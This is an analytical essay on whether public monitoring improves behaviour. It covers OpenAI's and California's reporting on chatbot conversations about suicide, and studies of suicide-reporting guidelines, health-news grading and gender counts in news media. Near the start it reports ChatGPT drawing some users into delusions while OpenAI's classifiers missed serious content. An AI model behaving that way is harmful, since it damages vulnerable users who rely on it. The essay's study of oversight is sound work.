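OpenAI published its October figures without any from earlier years, so nobody could tell whether things had improved. *Moral hazard*, an op-ed in DT Next, made this objection and called for regular reports, perhaps every quarter. OpenAI may not have had much earlier data for comparison. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, in Khaleej Times, reports that while ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and had not yet begun to search chats for signs of self-harm.

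In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that some content had got past its automatic filters, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. It also said that human reviewers could refer threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team of human reviewers who have to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. A backlog could mean that nobody reads a chat in time to help someone in danger. The backlog would matter less for measurement, because a small team can still produce a good estimate if it reads a random sample. If the team reads only the chats the classifier ranks as most serious, it will learn very little about the people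 the classifier misses.

### What California will collect

California's SB 243 deals directly with suicide, unlike the state laws on frontier models. It applies to *companion chatbots*, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. That may well include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since January 1, 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services, and publish its details. Anthropic has published such a protocol. It covers detection, the banner and the helplines, but doesn't mention the law or give any counts.

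As enacted, SB 243 requires chatbot operators to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting July 1, 2027. Operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from producing content about suicide. The reports can't include personal information about users, and the office must post the data online.

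This would give the public a yearly number from each operator, but the number would be hard to interpret. Referrals rise when a service gains users, more of its users are in distress, or the company makes its classifier more sensitive. The count can also include people who were never at risk. Anthropic's banner, for example, appears for fiction about suicide and for users who want to help somebody else. An operator that missed half of the people in danger could report fewer referrals than a careful competitor and look safer. The law doesn't require operators to report the number of users, the classifier's error rates or the share of answers that met a clinical standard. If an operator also published the first two and the dates it changed its classifier, its count would be much easier to compare from year to year.

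## Did guidelines and monitoring improve how newspapers report suicide?

Researchers have studied newspaper coverage of suicide since the 1970s, much longer than they have studied how chatbots handle the subject. After countries introduced reporting guidelines, their newspapers generally mentioned the suicide method less often and explained prevention more. Nobody knows how much of this change came from monitoring, because guidelines, training and contact with editors were usually introduced together.

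### Why suicide coverage is the best-studied case

Some news coverage of suicide leads to more suicides. Researchers call this the *Werther effect*, after a Goethe novel whose readers reportedly imitated the hero's death. The risk is greater when the coverage is prominent, concerns a celebrity or describes the method in detail. Australian Rotary Health's *Media Reporting of Suicide* describes a project that matched more than 4,000 media reports with suicides in the regions they reached. About a third of the reports were associated with an increase in suicides.

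Stories about people who survive a suicidal crisis can have the opposite effect. This is the *Papageno effect*, named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until others persuade him to live.

The World Health Organization (WHO) first published guidelines for journalists on reporting suicide in 2000. The 2023 version lists six things to do and eight to avoid. Many of these are easy to check, such as whether an article tells readers where to find help, but others take judgement, such as whether it oversimplifies the reasons for a death.

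### What 15 studies found

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries and regions. Fourteen compared reporting before and after guidelines came out, and three looked at suicide deaths. The table shows eight of the 13 recommendations the team could assess. A ratio above 1 means that more articles followed the recommendation after the guidelines came out.

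| Recommendation | Studies | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educate the public about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 | 1.30 to 1.88 |
| Don't describe the method | 12 | 1.33 | 1.15 to 1.53 |
| Don't oversimplify the reasons | 10 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.33 |
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 | 0.92 to 13.10 |
| Report stories of coping | 7 | 2.04 | 0.83 to 5.03 |
| Avoid sensational headlines | 12 | 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.13 |
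| Don't use photos, recordings or social media links | 11 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.04 |
| Don't report details of a suicide note | 6 | 0.96 | 0.93 to 1.00 |

A ratio of 1.33 means the share of articles leaving out the suicide method rose by a third. If 30 of every 100 articles left it out before the guidelines, about 40 did afterwards, and the other 60 still described it.

The first two results are the most convincing. They would remain clearly significant after a Bonferroni correction for 13 tests, but the result on oversimplifying would not. Small studies with unusually good results may also have inflated the ratio for oversimplifying. The ratio for telling readers where to find help is the largest in the table, but results varied so much between studies that the true average could be anything from a slight fall to a thirteenfold rise.

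The three studies of deaths, one from Austria and two from Canada, gave a combined ratio of 0.97. The interval runs from 0.84 to 1.11, so the result is compatible with anything from 16 percent fewer suicides to 11 percent more.

Several members of the team had written some of the studies they were combining. The team had hoped to test whether guidelines work better with training and newsroom visits, but many of the original papers didn't describe how the guidelines were promoted. The programmes in Canada, Israel, Australia and India are easier to compare because their organizers described how they approached journalists.

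### Forums and conversations in Canada

In April 2014, Canadian journalists released their own guidelines, called Mindset. The first edition matched the WHO's advice on some points, but it denied that coverage leads to imitation and suggested that journalists "cover suicides the same way they cover murders". Over the following months, more articles gave simplistic reasons for a suicide or described methods in detail, although more also mentioned warning signs and alternatives to suicide.

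Partly because of concerns about Mindset, a group of suicide prevention experts began approaching the national press in November 2015. Over three years they held two forums for journalists, editors and producers, the second at Toronto's Sunnybrook hospital. They also spoke at the journalists' annual conference, had many informal conversations with reporters and issued new guidelines through the Canadian Psychiatric Association. One of Mindset's main authors helped write the guidelines.

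Members of the same group then measured the results. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) sampled 900 articles from major Toronto newspapers and news sites, half from the six years before the first forum and half from the six years after it. The main comparison excludes the three years of the campaign, which leaves 450 earlier articles and 218 later ones.

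The share of articles that mentioned the suicide method fell from 53 to 18 percent. Photos of the person who had died almost disappeared, and the share of articles listing community resources rose from 1 to 28 percent. But the share giving simplistic reasons for suicide also rose, from 9 to 21 percent.

Mentions of the method fell, but detailed descriptions of it, which are more dangerous, did not. The share of articles with such descriptions went from 12 to 17 percent, a rise that could be due to chance.

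The share of articles about a particular person's death or suicidal crisis also fell, from 78 to 34 percent, while articles about research and policy became more common. If only articles about particular people ever mentioned a method, this change alone would have cut the share of articles mentioning one from 53 to about 23 percent, which is most of the observed fall to 18 percent. The campaign may have encouraged journalists to write about other aspects of suicide, which would also be a success. But the news changed too, and articles about assisted death, for example, fell from 20 to 2 percent of the sample.

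Checking an article against a list of dos and don'ts can also miss its main message. Sinyor and colleagues classified all 3,065 articles about suicide from 2020 and 2021 by their main story. More than half were about a death or an attempt, and fewer than 4 percent were about survival. Suicides in Greater Toronto fell from about 70 to 62 a month after the campaign, but the team couldn't distinguish this drop from chance in a time-series analysis.

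### Canada and Israel compared

Israel began a national suicide prevention programme in 2014. Its organizers held workshops for journalists and editors and sent guidelines to all the main newspapers, but they had less ongoing contact with the press than the Canadian group. *Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2025) compared 150 articles from each country. The 2012 figures below are the paper's totals minus the later articles, and they cover only 30 articles per country.

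| Share of articles that... | Canada, 2012 | Canada, 2016–2019 | Israel, 2012 | Israel, 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mention a method | 40% | 22% | 63% | 66% |
| give a simplistic reason | 23% | 29% | 80% | 58% |
| use a potentially harmful image | 7% | 2% | 53% | 7% |
| explain how to intervene | 7% | 33% | 0% | 3% |
| list warning signs | 0% | 18% | 37% | 16% |

Canada did better than Israel on methods, how to intervene and warning signs, but Israel did better on images and simplistic reasons. If continuing contact worked better, Canada should have improved more on all of these. The trend clearly differed between the countries on only two of the items tested, warning signs and coverage of celebrities, and both favoured Canada. The Canadian papers were broadsheets and the Israeli ones tabloids, so editors may also have had different problems to fix.

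The researchers report that the share of Israeli articles that glorified suicide rose from zero in 2012 to 42 percent later. This rise is probably a coding artefact. The researchers added the glorification item partway through the Israeli study, and only 120 of the 150 articles have a score for it. Exactly 120 articles date from 2016 to 2019, so the 2012 articles were probably never scored for it.

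Canadian readers still probably see many more articles that mention a method than Israeli readers do, because the Canadian press writes about suicide so often. The 3,065 Canadian articles came from five news outlets over two years, while Israel's two tabloids together published 30 to 51 a year. Monitoring only percentages would not show this difference in volume.

### Newsroom visits in Australia

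Australia's government started the Mindframe programme in 1999 and still funds it, according to Mindframe. Everymind, formerly the Hunter Institute of Mental Health, runs it. Journalists helped develop the programme's guidelines, which came out in 2002. Staff then took them to newsrooms through briefings, drop-in visits and follow-up advice.

*The Media Monitoring Project* (Pirkis, Blood and colleagues, 2008) reports 277 visits to 125 outlets between February 2003 and August 2007, though its breakdown by outlet adds up to only 162 visits. Either way, 106 of the outlets received one visit.

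The government also paid for the project, which compared a year of coverage from before the 2002 guidelines with a year from 2006–07. A media retrieval company searched 632 newspapers, television stations and radio stations, and coders rated a random sample of items on nine points, such as whether an item discussed the method in detail. Reporting improved significantly on almost every point, according to Pirkis and Dare's *Changes in Media Reporting of Suicide in Australia Between 2000/01 and 2006/07*.

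Over the same period, the number of items about suicide rose from 4,813 to 8,363. Unless the share of items with a harmful feature fell by more than 42 percent, the public was exposed to more of them than before.

Pirkis and colleagues used the visit records to plot the quality of each outlet's reporting against the number of visits it had received. This tests for an effect of the visits better than a simple before-and-after comparison does, but the visits weren't assigned at random, and an editor who welcomes five of them probably already cares about the subject.

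Mindframe now also responds to individual articles. In the first half of 2025, it contacted outlets 207 times about articles that didn't follow the guidelines (Mindframe, 2025). This is the most direct feedback of the four programmes, because an editor hears about a specific article and may still be able to correct it online. Journalists can also ask for advice before they publish. Staff gave media outlets real-time support 29 times in six months (Mindframe, 2024). Both figures measure activity, so they can't show whether reporting improved.

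### Public scorecards in India

India's Project SIREN is the closest of these programmes to longitudinal monitoring. The Centre for Mental Health Law and Policy (CMHLP) in Pune created it with the Thakur Foundation (Sutaria, 2020, *Project SIREN*). The Press Council of India had endorsed the WHO guidelines in 2019, but few newspapers followed them. On September 10, 2020, CMHLP began publishing quarterly scores for nine leading English-language newspapers.

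*Application of a Scorecard Tool for Assessing and Engaging Media* (Vijayakumar, Shastri and colleagues, 2021) describes a scorecard in which coders check each article for ten good practices and ten bad ones. A newspaper gets two scores, the average number of good practices per article and the average number of bad ones. The designers left out criteria that depend heavily on a coder's judgment, such as sensational language.

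CMHLP publishes the results for each newspaper by name. Its *Media reporting scorecard by newspaper* shows, for example, that in the first quarter only 2 of 579 articles in The Times of India told readers where to find help. One of the project's advisers told Sutaria that the aim was to show newspapers how they could improve, not to "name and shame" anyone. CMHLP also offers journalists a checklist and an online course, and has given an annual award since 2021, according to its *Reporting suicide with care*.

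Newspapers' scores didn't improve in the first year. Across 5,481 articles, the average number of good practices per article fell every quarter, from 1.31 to 0.99, according to CMHLP's *Project SIREN Newspapers* (2022). The average number of bad practices barely changed, from 3.32 to 3.29. Newspapers saw no scores until September, so only the last two quarters could show an effect, and CMHLP considers that too early to judge.

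The fall in good practices may not mean that reporting got worse. Two items account for all of it, and the other eight together rose slightly. The share of articles with facts from an official source, usually the police, dropped from 82 percent in the first quarter to about 64 percent over the other three. The share that linked suicide to poor mental health dropped from 22 to about 12 percent. CMHLP lists the first quarter's researchers separately from those who worked on the later quarters, so some of the drop could come from a change of coders. Changing the AI model that grades a chatbot's answers can cause the same problem.

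### What changed in Tamil Nadu

A separate study by Armstrong, Haregu and colleagues (2025), *Progress towards prevention of suicide in India by improving print media reporting*, covers a longer period. It compared nine newspapers in the southern state of Tamil Nadu in only two years, 2016 and 2023, because the researchers couldn't get back issues for the years in between. Armstrong and a co-author, Lakshmi Vijayakumar, also advised SIREN.

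The improvements were small. The share of articles that mentioned the method fell from 92.7 to 86.5 percent, and the share with contact details for a support service rose from 2.5 to 8.8 percent. But explanations that blamed a single cause rose from 53 to 71 percent, and photos of suicidal people also became more common.

The share of articles that left out the suicide method rose from 7.3 to 13.5 percent in Tamil Nadu and from 47.3 to 82.1 percent in Toronto. By the meta-analysis's measure, the ratio of the later share to the earlier one, Tamil Nadu improved more (1.85) than Toronto (1.74). A ratio can be large when few articles followed the recommendation to begin with, so a monitor should publish the percentages too.

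Most of the improvement came from two English-language newspapers. At The Hindu, the share of articles that mentioned the suicide method fell from 86 percent to 14 percent in 2023, although that year's sample had only 14 articles, two of which mentioned it. At the New Indian Express, the share fell from 90 to 31 percent, and the share of articles with contact details rose from zero to 75 percent. The five Tamil-language newspapers hardly changed.

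SIREN scores only English-language publications, so the Tamil newspapers are a rough comparison group. The contrast with them is what we would expect if SIREN worked, but the Press Council also distributed its guidelines in English. The Hindu was also considering changes by 2018, before either the guidelines or SIREN. It had a long relationship with SNEHA, a suicide prevention charity in Chennai that Vijayakumar founded, and had run free advertisements for the charity's helpline volunteers. The newspaper decided to write its own policy on suicide coverage after SNEHA invited the company's chairman to an event.

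The New Indian Express is a more promising example of monitoring. In SIREN's first year, the newspaper's articles averaged only 0.97 good practices. CMHLP's *Methodology* counts current contact details as two good practices, so a newspaper that included them in 75 percent of its articles would average 1.5 from those alone. Unless its Tamil Nadu pages were already much better than its other editions, the newspaper must have improved after SIREN began publishing scores. But India also released a national suicide prevention strategy in 2022, and Armstrong and colleagues don't know how the newspaper made the change.

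### How to isolate the effect of monitoring

All of these are before-and-after studies without a proper control group. If reporting improved after a country introduced guidelines, trained journalists and started scoring newspapers, any of the three could be responsible, and so could a change in public attitudes.

Austria introduced guidelines in 1987, and Scotti Requena and colleagues report that suicides fell most clearly in regions where the media worked closely with the guidelines' developers. That contact may have helped, but those regions may also have differed in other ways.

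Criticism may also improve reporting without new guidelines. The designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain died by suicide three days apart in June 2018, and the coverage of Spade's death drew heavy criticism. *Newspaper Adherence to Media Reporting Guidelines for the Suicide Deaths* (Sheftall, Tissue and colleagues, 2019) examined how ten US newspapers reported each death. On average, the newspapers followed 6.8 of 14 recommendations for Spade and 8.0 for Bourdain. The guidelines hadn't changed between the two deaths, so the criticism may have helped. But the change came from only five newspapers, and coverage of the two deaths could have differed for many other reasons.

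A randomized trial could give a much clearer answer. SIREN plans to expand to newspapers in Hindi and other Indian languages. It could send the guidelines to 40 newspapers it has never scored, measure all of them for a year without telling them the results, and then choose 20 at random to start receiving their scores. It could also train a random half of each group. Newspapers in Tamil Nadu each publish about one article on suicide a day, and at that rate each newspaper in the trial would provide about 90 articles a quarter. The scores would have to stay private during the trial, so it would test the effect of feedback but not of public pressure.

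Randomizing the items on the scorecard would need fewer newspapers. CMHLP could tell each newspaper its results for ten randomly chosen items and withhold the other ten. If the newspaper improved more on the items it heard about, the feedback probably helped. This could also suit a monitor of chatbots, because the companies that serve most users are too few to divide into groups. But an editor who hears about missing helplines may start to take more care over everything, and the comparison would then understate the effect.

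## Did grading or counting news coverage change it?

The suicide-reporting campaigns combined measurement with guidelines, training and newsroom visits. Some other programmes did little more than measure the news and publish the results, so they are closer to a test of monitoring alone. HealthNewsReview in the United States and Media Doctor in Australia graded health stories. The Global Media Monitoring Project and the BBC's 50:50 project counted how often women appeared. The figures improved in all four, but much of HealthNewsReview's rise may have come from a decision to stop reviewing television. The figures rose fastest in 50:50, where BBC teams volunteered to count their own guests.

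### Ten criteria for a health story

Gary Schwitzer, a journalism professor who had headed CNN's medical news unit, launched HealthNewsReview in 2006. He modelled it on Media Doctor, which researchers in Newcastle, Australia, had started two years earlier. Both sites used the same ten criteria to review news stories about drugs, tests, surgery, diets and other treatments.

A story had to discuss the treatment's cost, give numbers for its benefits and harms, and show that the reporter understood how good the evidence was. It had to compare the treatment with the alternatives and say whether it was available and whether it was really new. The reporter had to use independent sources and could not rely mainly on a press release. The story had to avoid *disease-mongering*, which means exaggerating how common or serious a condition is.

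Reviewers marked each criterion as satisfactory, unsatisfactory or not applicable, and the share of satisfactory marks determined the story's star rating. HealthNewsReview used three reviewers per story. According to Nieman Lab, its last review gave one star to a Guardian story headlined "Virtual reality to help detect early risk of Alzheimer's". The reviewers, who included a doctor and a science writer, pointed out that the researchers hadn't yet recruited anyone for the study.

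Two Media Doctor volunteers, mostly clinicians and researchers, rated each story separately and then settled their differences, with a third reviewer if necessary. Wilson, Bonevski and colleagues (2009), in *Media Reporting of Health Interventions*, explain that a new reviewer worked alongside an experienced one for about the first year, and that a core group of eight did most of the reviews from the start. A change of coders may have distorted the scores of India's Project SIREN, but this is less of a concern for Media Doctor.

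### How dropping television raised the average

Across 1,889 HealthNewsReview reviews up to 2013, the share of criteria that the average story met rose from just under half in the years to 2010 to almost 70 percent after that. Six of the ten criteria improved significantly.

But the site stopped routinely reviewing television stories after 2009. Without the television stories from earlier years, only one of the six improvements, the one on disease-mongering, remains statistically significant.

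A monitor's average score can rise just because it reviews a different mix of outlets. Suppose it reviews 100 stories in its first year. Forty are from television and each meet three of the ten criteria, and sixty are from newspapers and each meet six, so the average is 4.8. The next year it reviews only newspaper stories, which still meet six criteria each. The average rises by a quarter, to 6, even though journalists haven't changed how they report.

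The reason for dropping television makes the problem worse. Television stories didn't seem to be improving, so the staff decided to spend their time on media they might have more influence over. That was a sensible use of a small budget, but it removed from the record the outlets on which the reviews seemed to have no effect, and any monitor that drops such cases will tend to report progress.

Newspapers and websites may have improved despite the result without television. Leaving out television leaves fewer early stories to compare with, so a real but modest improvement could fail to reach statistical significance. However, the reviewers recorded no improvement in how well stories quantified harms, and stories became significantly worse at establishing whether a treatment was new.

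Reviewers also changed how they applied the criteria. They judged the press-release criterion applicable to 5 stories in the earlier period and 225 in the later one. Journalists can't have started using press releases that suddenly, so the reviewers probably began to apply the criterion more widely. A monitor can change in this way even if its sources and written criteria stay fixed.

### A small improvement in Australia

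Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,230 Media Doctor reviews from March 2004 to the middle of 2008. They compared types of outlet separately, which protects against the television problem. The differences between them were large:

| Type of outlet | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| Broadsheet newspapers | 58% |
| Tabloid newspapers | 48% |
| Online news | 48% |
| Commercial current affairs television | 33% |

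Online news improved by 5.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 9.0. The other types of outlet showed no trend. The date of a story explained only 1.5 percent of the variation in online scores, so a reader comparing two stories published four years apart would hardly have noticed the improvement.

Wilson and colleagues compared the first half of the reviews with the second and found significant improvement on three of the ten criteria they tested. The share of stories that put adequate numbers on a treatment's benefits rose from 29 to 36 percent, the share that described the alternatives from 44 to 51 percent, and the share that described harms from 13 to 18 percent. Only one of the three p-values would pass a Bonferroni correction. The comparisons pool all the outlets, so a shift in the mix of outlets could have contributed.

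Nobody measured outlets that Media Doctor did not review, so the online improvement could have come from the reviews, from websites hiring better health reporters, or from a change in the kinds of treatment in the news.

Health reporting remained poor in both countries. HealthNewsReview found overall that less than a third of news stories dealt adequately with costs and less than 40 percent with harms. Oxman, Larun and colleagues (2022) pooled results from studies in several countries in *Quality of information in news media reports* and found similar figures, 18 percent for costs and 40 percent for harms, although they had low confidence in the second. They concluded that teaching the public to judge health claims was more important than improving the news.

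### How the grades reached journalists

Media Doctor emailed journalists and outlets when it reviewed their work, typically about two weeks after finding the story. Outlets that agreed also got periodic reports comparing them with others. The site published scores for outlets but didn't list journalists' names.

The person who got the email couldn't always fix the problem. In interviews with the Media Doctor team, Australian health journalists described senior managers who wanted only relative results because these made more sensational stories. If a drug cuts the risk of a disease from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the relative result is a 50 percent reduction and the absolute result is one fewer case per 1,000 people. Many of the journalists admitted they didn't understand the difference. A low score on this criterion could therefore mean that a reporter needed training, or that an editor had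 overruled a trained reporter.

HealthNewsReview relied more on publicity. It had about 700,000 visitors a year and a weekly newsletter with 6,000 subscribers, and Schwitzer had its ten criteria printed on mousepads. Some journalists used the criteria. In Undark's *With Funding Scarce, HealthNewsReview.org Hurtles Toward Closure*, Ivan Oransky, then president of the Association of Health Care Journalists, describes giving them to staff at Reuters and having journalism students at New York University rate articles with them. Julia Belluz of Vox said she and her colleagues "really took those reviews to heart".

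Maggie Fox, a senior health writer at NBC News, told Undark that the site was "mean-spirited" and never did its job well. She objected that its reviewers didn't ask journalists for comment before publishing criticism, and that its criteria required long stories from newsrooms with strict word limits. Schwitzer replied that health readers want depth, and that in 12 years nobody had proposed better criteria.

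Vox had the highest average in the site's final rankings, 4.46 stars over 26 reviews. The big television networks did badly, even though the site was by then reviewing their online articles. Vox publishes long articles, which have room for all ten criteria, and its reporters may have welcomed the reviews because they were favorable, so its high average doesn't show that listening to the reviews helped. The same problem makes it hard to judge the effect of Australia's newsroom visits on suicide reporting.

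### Counting women on one day every five years

The Global Media Monitoring Project measures something much simpler, the share of people in the news who are women. Activists and researchers agreed on the idea at a conference in Bangkok in 1994. Every five years since 1995, volunteers in many countries have counted the people who appear in the news on a single day. On May 6, 2025, teams in 94 countries coded 30,049 stories containing 58,563 people (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025, *Who Makes the News?*). The table shows the percentage who were women.

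| | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, television and radio | 17 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| Science and health stories in those media | 27 | 21 | 22 | 32 | 35 | 30 | 36 |
| News websites | – | – | – | – | 25 | 28 | 29 |

Women's share in the traditional media rose by nine percentage points in thirty years, but by only two since 2010. It would reach half in about 80 years at the average pace since 1995, or in about 180 years at the pace since 2010.

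Women's share rose more in some subjects than it did overall, from 7 to 22 percent in stories about politics and from 10 to 25 percent in stories about the economy. More women entered politics and business over those decades, so much of this increase could have happened even if no one had counted.

The project was never well suited to changing individual newsrooms. UN Women, which supported the 2025 round, announced the main results in September, four months after the monitoring day, and the full report followed in December. An editor who made changes in response would have to wait until 2030 for the next measurement. The samples are also too small to score individual outlets. The British teams coded 570 stories from 47 outlets, about 12 each. The results are more useful to campaigners. In 1995 the United Nations conference on women in Beijing encouraged groups to monitor media outlets and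 show them the findings, and the project has supplied figures for this ever since.

### The risk of a single day

A single day's news can be very unusual. On May 6, 2025, military tension with India dominated the news in Pakistan, where stories about shelling, troops and politicians' statements are mostly reported by men and mostly about men. Women made up 13 percent of the people in the news, down from 18 percent in 2020, and 4 percent of reporters, down from 16 percent (Pakistan Press Foundation's *Women Reporters' Share in Pakistan's Media Falls to 4%, Reports GMMP 2025*). The monitors found no women reporters on television, radio or online.

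The foundation's article describes this as a reversal of earlier gains. It may be, but that day's news alone could have produced the same figures. Monitoring a few weeks earlier might have shown a small rise in Pakistan.

In Britain, the same day's news probably pushed the figures the other way. News sites were full of pictures from the Met Gala, a celebrity event in New York the night before, while papers and broadcasters marked 80 years since the end of the Second World War in Europe. Women's share in online news rose from 27 percent in 2020 to 42 percent. In the Global Media Monitoring Project's *England, Northern Ireland, Scotland and Wales National Report*, the British coordinators call the increase significant but link it to the Met Gala coverage.

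Accidents like these partly cancel out across 94 countries, so the global 26 percent is much more reliable than any one country's figure. But an event that dominates the news worldwide can still distort the global figures. The 2020 round took place during the pandemic, and women's share in science and health stories fell from 35 to 30 percent in the traditional media and from 41 to 31 percent online. By 2025 it had recovered to 36 percent in both. A reader who saw only the 2015 and 2020 rounds might have concluded that women were becoming less common as health experts in the news.

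Coding more stories from the same day wouldn't help, because they would all be about the same events. The volunteers could instead code the same number of stories from five or six days spread over several months. This would add more organizational work than coding time, but it would lose the publicity of a global monitoring day.

The number of countries has also changed, from 71 in 1995 to 94 in 2025. If the new countries have more or fewer women in the news than the original ones, the global average will move for the same reason that HealthNewsReview's did. Comparing only the countries that took part in every round would show whether this happened.

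### The BBC's 50:50 project

In January 2017 the BBC presenter Ros Atkins and two producers began counting the women on their programme, a nightly news hour called *Outside Source*. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, traces the idea to a long drive on which Atkins listened to an hour-long BBC radio programme with no women on it. He had raised the subject with managers for years and felt that the BBC was in "a constant state of trying". He got the idea for a different approach when he visited technology companies in Silicon Valley, where staff looked at data all the time.

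After each broadcast, the team spent a minute or two tallying its contributors and shared the result immediately. It added up the figures each month. The team counted only the guests and experts it could choose, leaving out the BBC's own presenters and people it had to include because of the news, such as politicians and eyewitnesses. There was no quota, and the best guest always went on air.

Women's share of these contributors rose from 39 percent in January to 44 in February, 47 in March and 51 in April, and was still 51 percent eighteen months later. Three rises in a row could be luck, but a lucky increase would be unlikely to last that long, so the change at *Outside Source* was very probably real.

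Besides counting, the team looked for women who were experts on subjects where they had always called men, and helped those who were nervous about television. One defence commentator who had refused to appear on screen stood beside Atkins during a 45-minute rehearsal before her first broadcast. The count measured how far the team had to go, but they got there by finding and preparing these guests, so another programme that only counted might see much less change.

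Other BBC teams joined voluntarily and shared their figures with one another. The number of teams grew from 84 in April 2018 to more than 500 a year later. The project publishes results for one "challenge month" each spring. Of the programmes that had been counting for at least a year in April 2019, 74 percent had reached half, up from 27 percent a year earlier, according to Press Gazette's *Marr and Politics Live among BBC news programmes to hit 50:50*. In March 2020, 78 percent of teams that had been members for at least two years reached half, as did two thirds of all the output measured (FIPP's *BBC equality project reports significant increase in female representation*).

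A smaller share of BBC teams reached half in 2022 than in 2021. The Press and Journal reports 70 percent for March 2021, and Digital Content Next reports 61 percent for March 2022. New teams kept joining, so the two figures cover different groups. A closer comparison is between teams with two years' membership in March 2020 and teams with four years' membership in March 2022, since both had joined by the spring of 2018. The share of this group that reached half fell from 78 to 69 percent. Some teams may have closed or stopped sending in figures, but the group seems to have slipped back a little.

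One possible reason is that the project had grown more complicated. Atkins had asked colleagues to count only one thing because he expected them to say they had no time for three or four. By 2022, 250 of the 750 teams were also counting disabled contributors and those from ethnic minorities, according to FIPP's *BBC 50:50 Project sees strong progress on disability and ethnicity representation* (2022). The pandemic had also changed which programmes were on air and whom they could book, so the extra counting may not have contributed.

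### An outside count of the same month

Researchers at City, University of London counted experts on six leading British news programmes, two of them from the BBC, five days a month. In March 2020, when 78 percent of the BBC's longer-standing teams reached half women, the six programmes had 2.7 male experts for every woman, so women were 27 percent of the experts. This was the worst result in three years, according to *Male experts on UK news programmes peak during March 2020* (2020).

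Both results can be right, because the two projects count different people. City's researchers count anyone interviewed for their authority, including government ministers, but leave out witnesses and case studies. The 50:50 teams count case studies, analysts and reporters but leave out people central to the story, such as the prime minister. That March, as the government decided how to respond to the coronavirus, politicians and their advisers filled the news, and more than five in six of those interviewed were men.

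It is reasonable to leave the prime minister out of the count, because a producer can't choose who holds the job and people soon stop paying attention to a score they can't affect. But the people producers can't choose often have the most authority and airtime. A programme could interview men about every major decision of the day, balance them with women as case studies and reporters, and truthfully report that women made up half of the people counted, while viewers still saw mostly men in charge. A monitor could avoid this by publishing one figure for the contributors a team chooses and another for everybody who appears.

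The BBC's programmes didn't stand out in City's later counts either. Lacroix (2024) gives the results for one week a month from November 2023 to April 2024:

| Programme | Men per woman | Women's share of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 5 News | 1.50 | 40% |
| Sky News Breakfast | 2.02 | 33% |
| Channel 4 News | 2.07 | 33% |
| Today (BBC Radio 4) | 2.14 | 32% |
| BBC News at Ten | 2.28 | 30% |
| ITV News at Ten | 2.39 | 29% |

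The editor of BBC News at Ten had said in 2020 that 50:50 was helping the programme. The programme had improved since 2018, when women were about 24 percent of its experts, but three competitors outside the BBC were ahead of it. Six programmes are too few to judge a project with hundreds of teams, and flagship news programmes interview many politicians. Still, if self-counting had transformed the BBC's most important news programmes, this comparison should have shown some sign of it.

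### Does frequent self-counting work better?

Across the four programmes, journalists appear to improve more when they see their own figures more often, but this comparison does not establish that the frequency caused the improvement. The global project reports every five years and has recorded a gain of two points since 2010. Media Doctor reported on individual stories within weeks and recorded a gain of about five points in one type of outlet. *Outside Source* shared its figures after every broadcast and gained twelve points in four months.

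The idea is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The BBC teams volunteered, so they probably included the people who cared most and had already decided to change, whereas health reporters didn't ask HealthNewsReview to grade them. The BBC teams also counted their own contributors and knew which month's results the project would publish. Even an honest producer who wants to reach half has a reason to book one more woman in the last week of March, and to decide that a man who was a borderline case was central to the story.

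The tasks also differ in difficulty. A producer can change the next programme's score by calling a different professor. A health reporter who wants to quantify a drug's harms has to find the trial, understand its statistics and persuade an editor to allow two paragraphs for it. We would expect faster progress on the first task even if both groups got the same feedback.

The 50:50 project had no control group, and women were becoming more common on British news programmes before it began and at broadcasters outside it. City, University of London reports that there were 4.4 male experts for every female expert in 2013 and 3.2 in 2015, before Atkins started counting. By 2021 there were 2.2.

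Monitoring by outsiders may have contributed to that earlier rise. From March 2012 to October 2013, Lis Howell, a professor at City and a former broadcasting executive, used students' counts to publish monthly comparisons of named programmes in the trade magazine Broadcast. She asked broadcasters to pledge to have no more than three men for every woman, and Sky News and Channel 4 agreed at once. The BBC's training arm responded with a day of media training for women experts, and 2,000 women applied for the 30 places. At a conference in 2016, the editors of all six programmes credited the project with changing attitudes.

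Editors are likely to be polite when they speak at a conference held by the people who count their guests, and the training may have had more effect than the counts. But Howell's comparisons resembled 50:50 in that each programme got its own figure every month and competitors could see it. If these features are what matter, it may make little difference whether the journalists or somebody else does the counting.

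Results from organizations outside the BBC that adopted 50:50 don't settle whether counting changes coverage. In March 2022, 73 percent of the partners that had started below half had a better balance than when they began. But some of them probably started with an unusually bad month, and they would tend to improve even if they did nothing. Counting for several months before setting a target would give a fairer starting point.

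The BBC could have run a proper test at little cost. Hundreds of teams joined between 2018 and 2022, and the project could have randomly chosen which ones began counting immediately and which waited six months. Since both groups would have volunteered, a difference between them would have shown the effect of counting. Outsiders would have had to count both groups' coverage from recordings, because the waiting teams couldn't count their own coverage without starting the practice being tested. Where recordings survive, researchers could still compare teams before and after they joined with teams that never joined.

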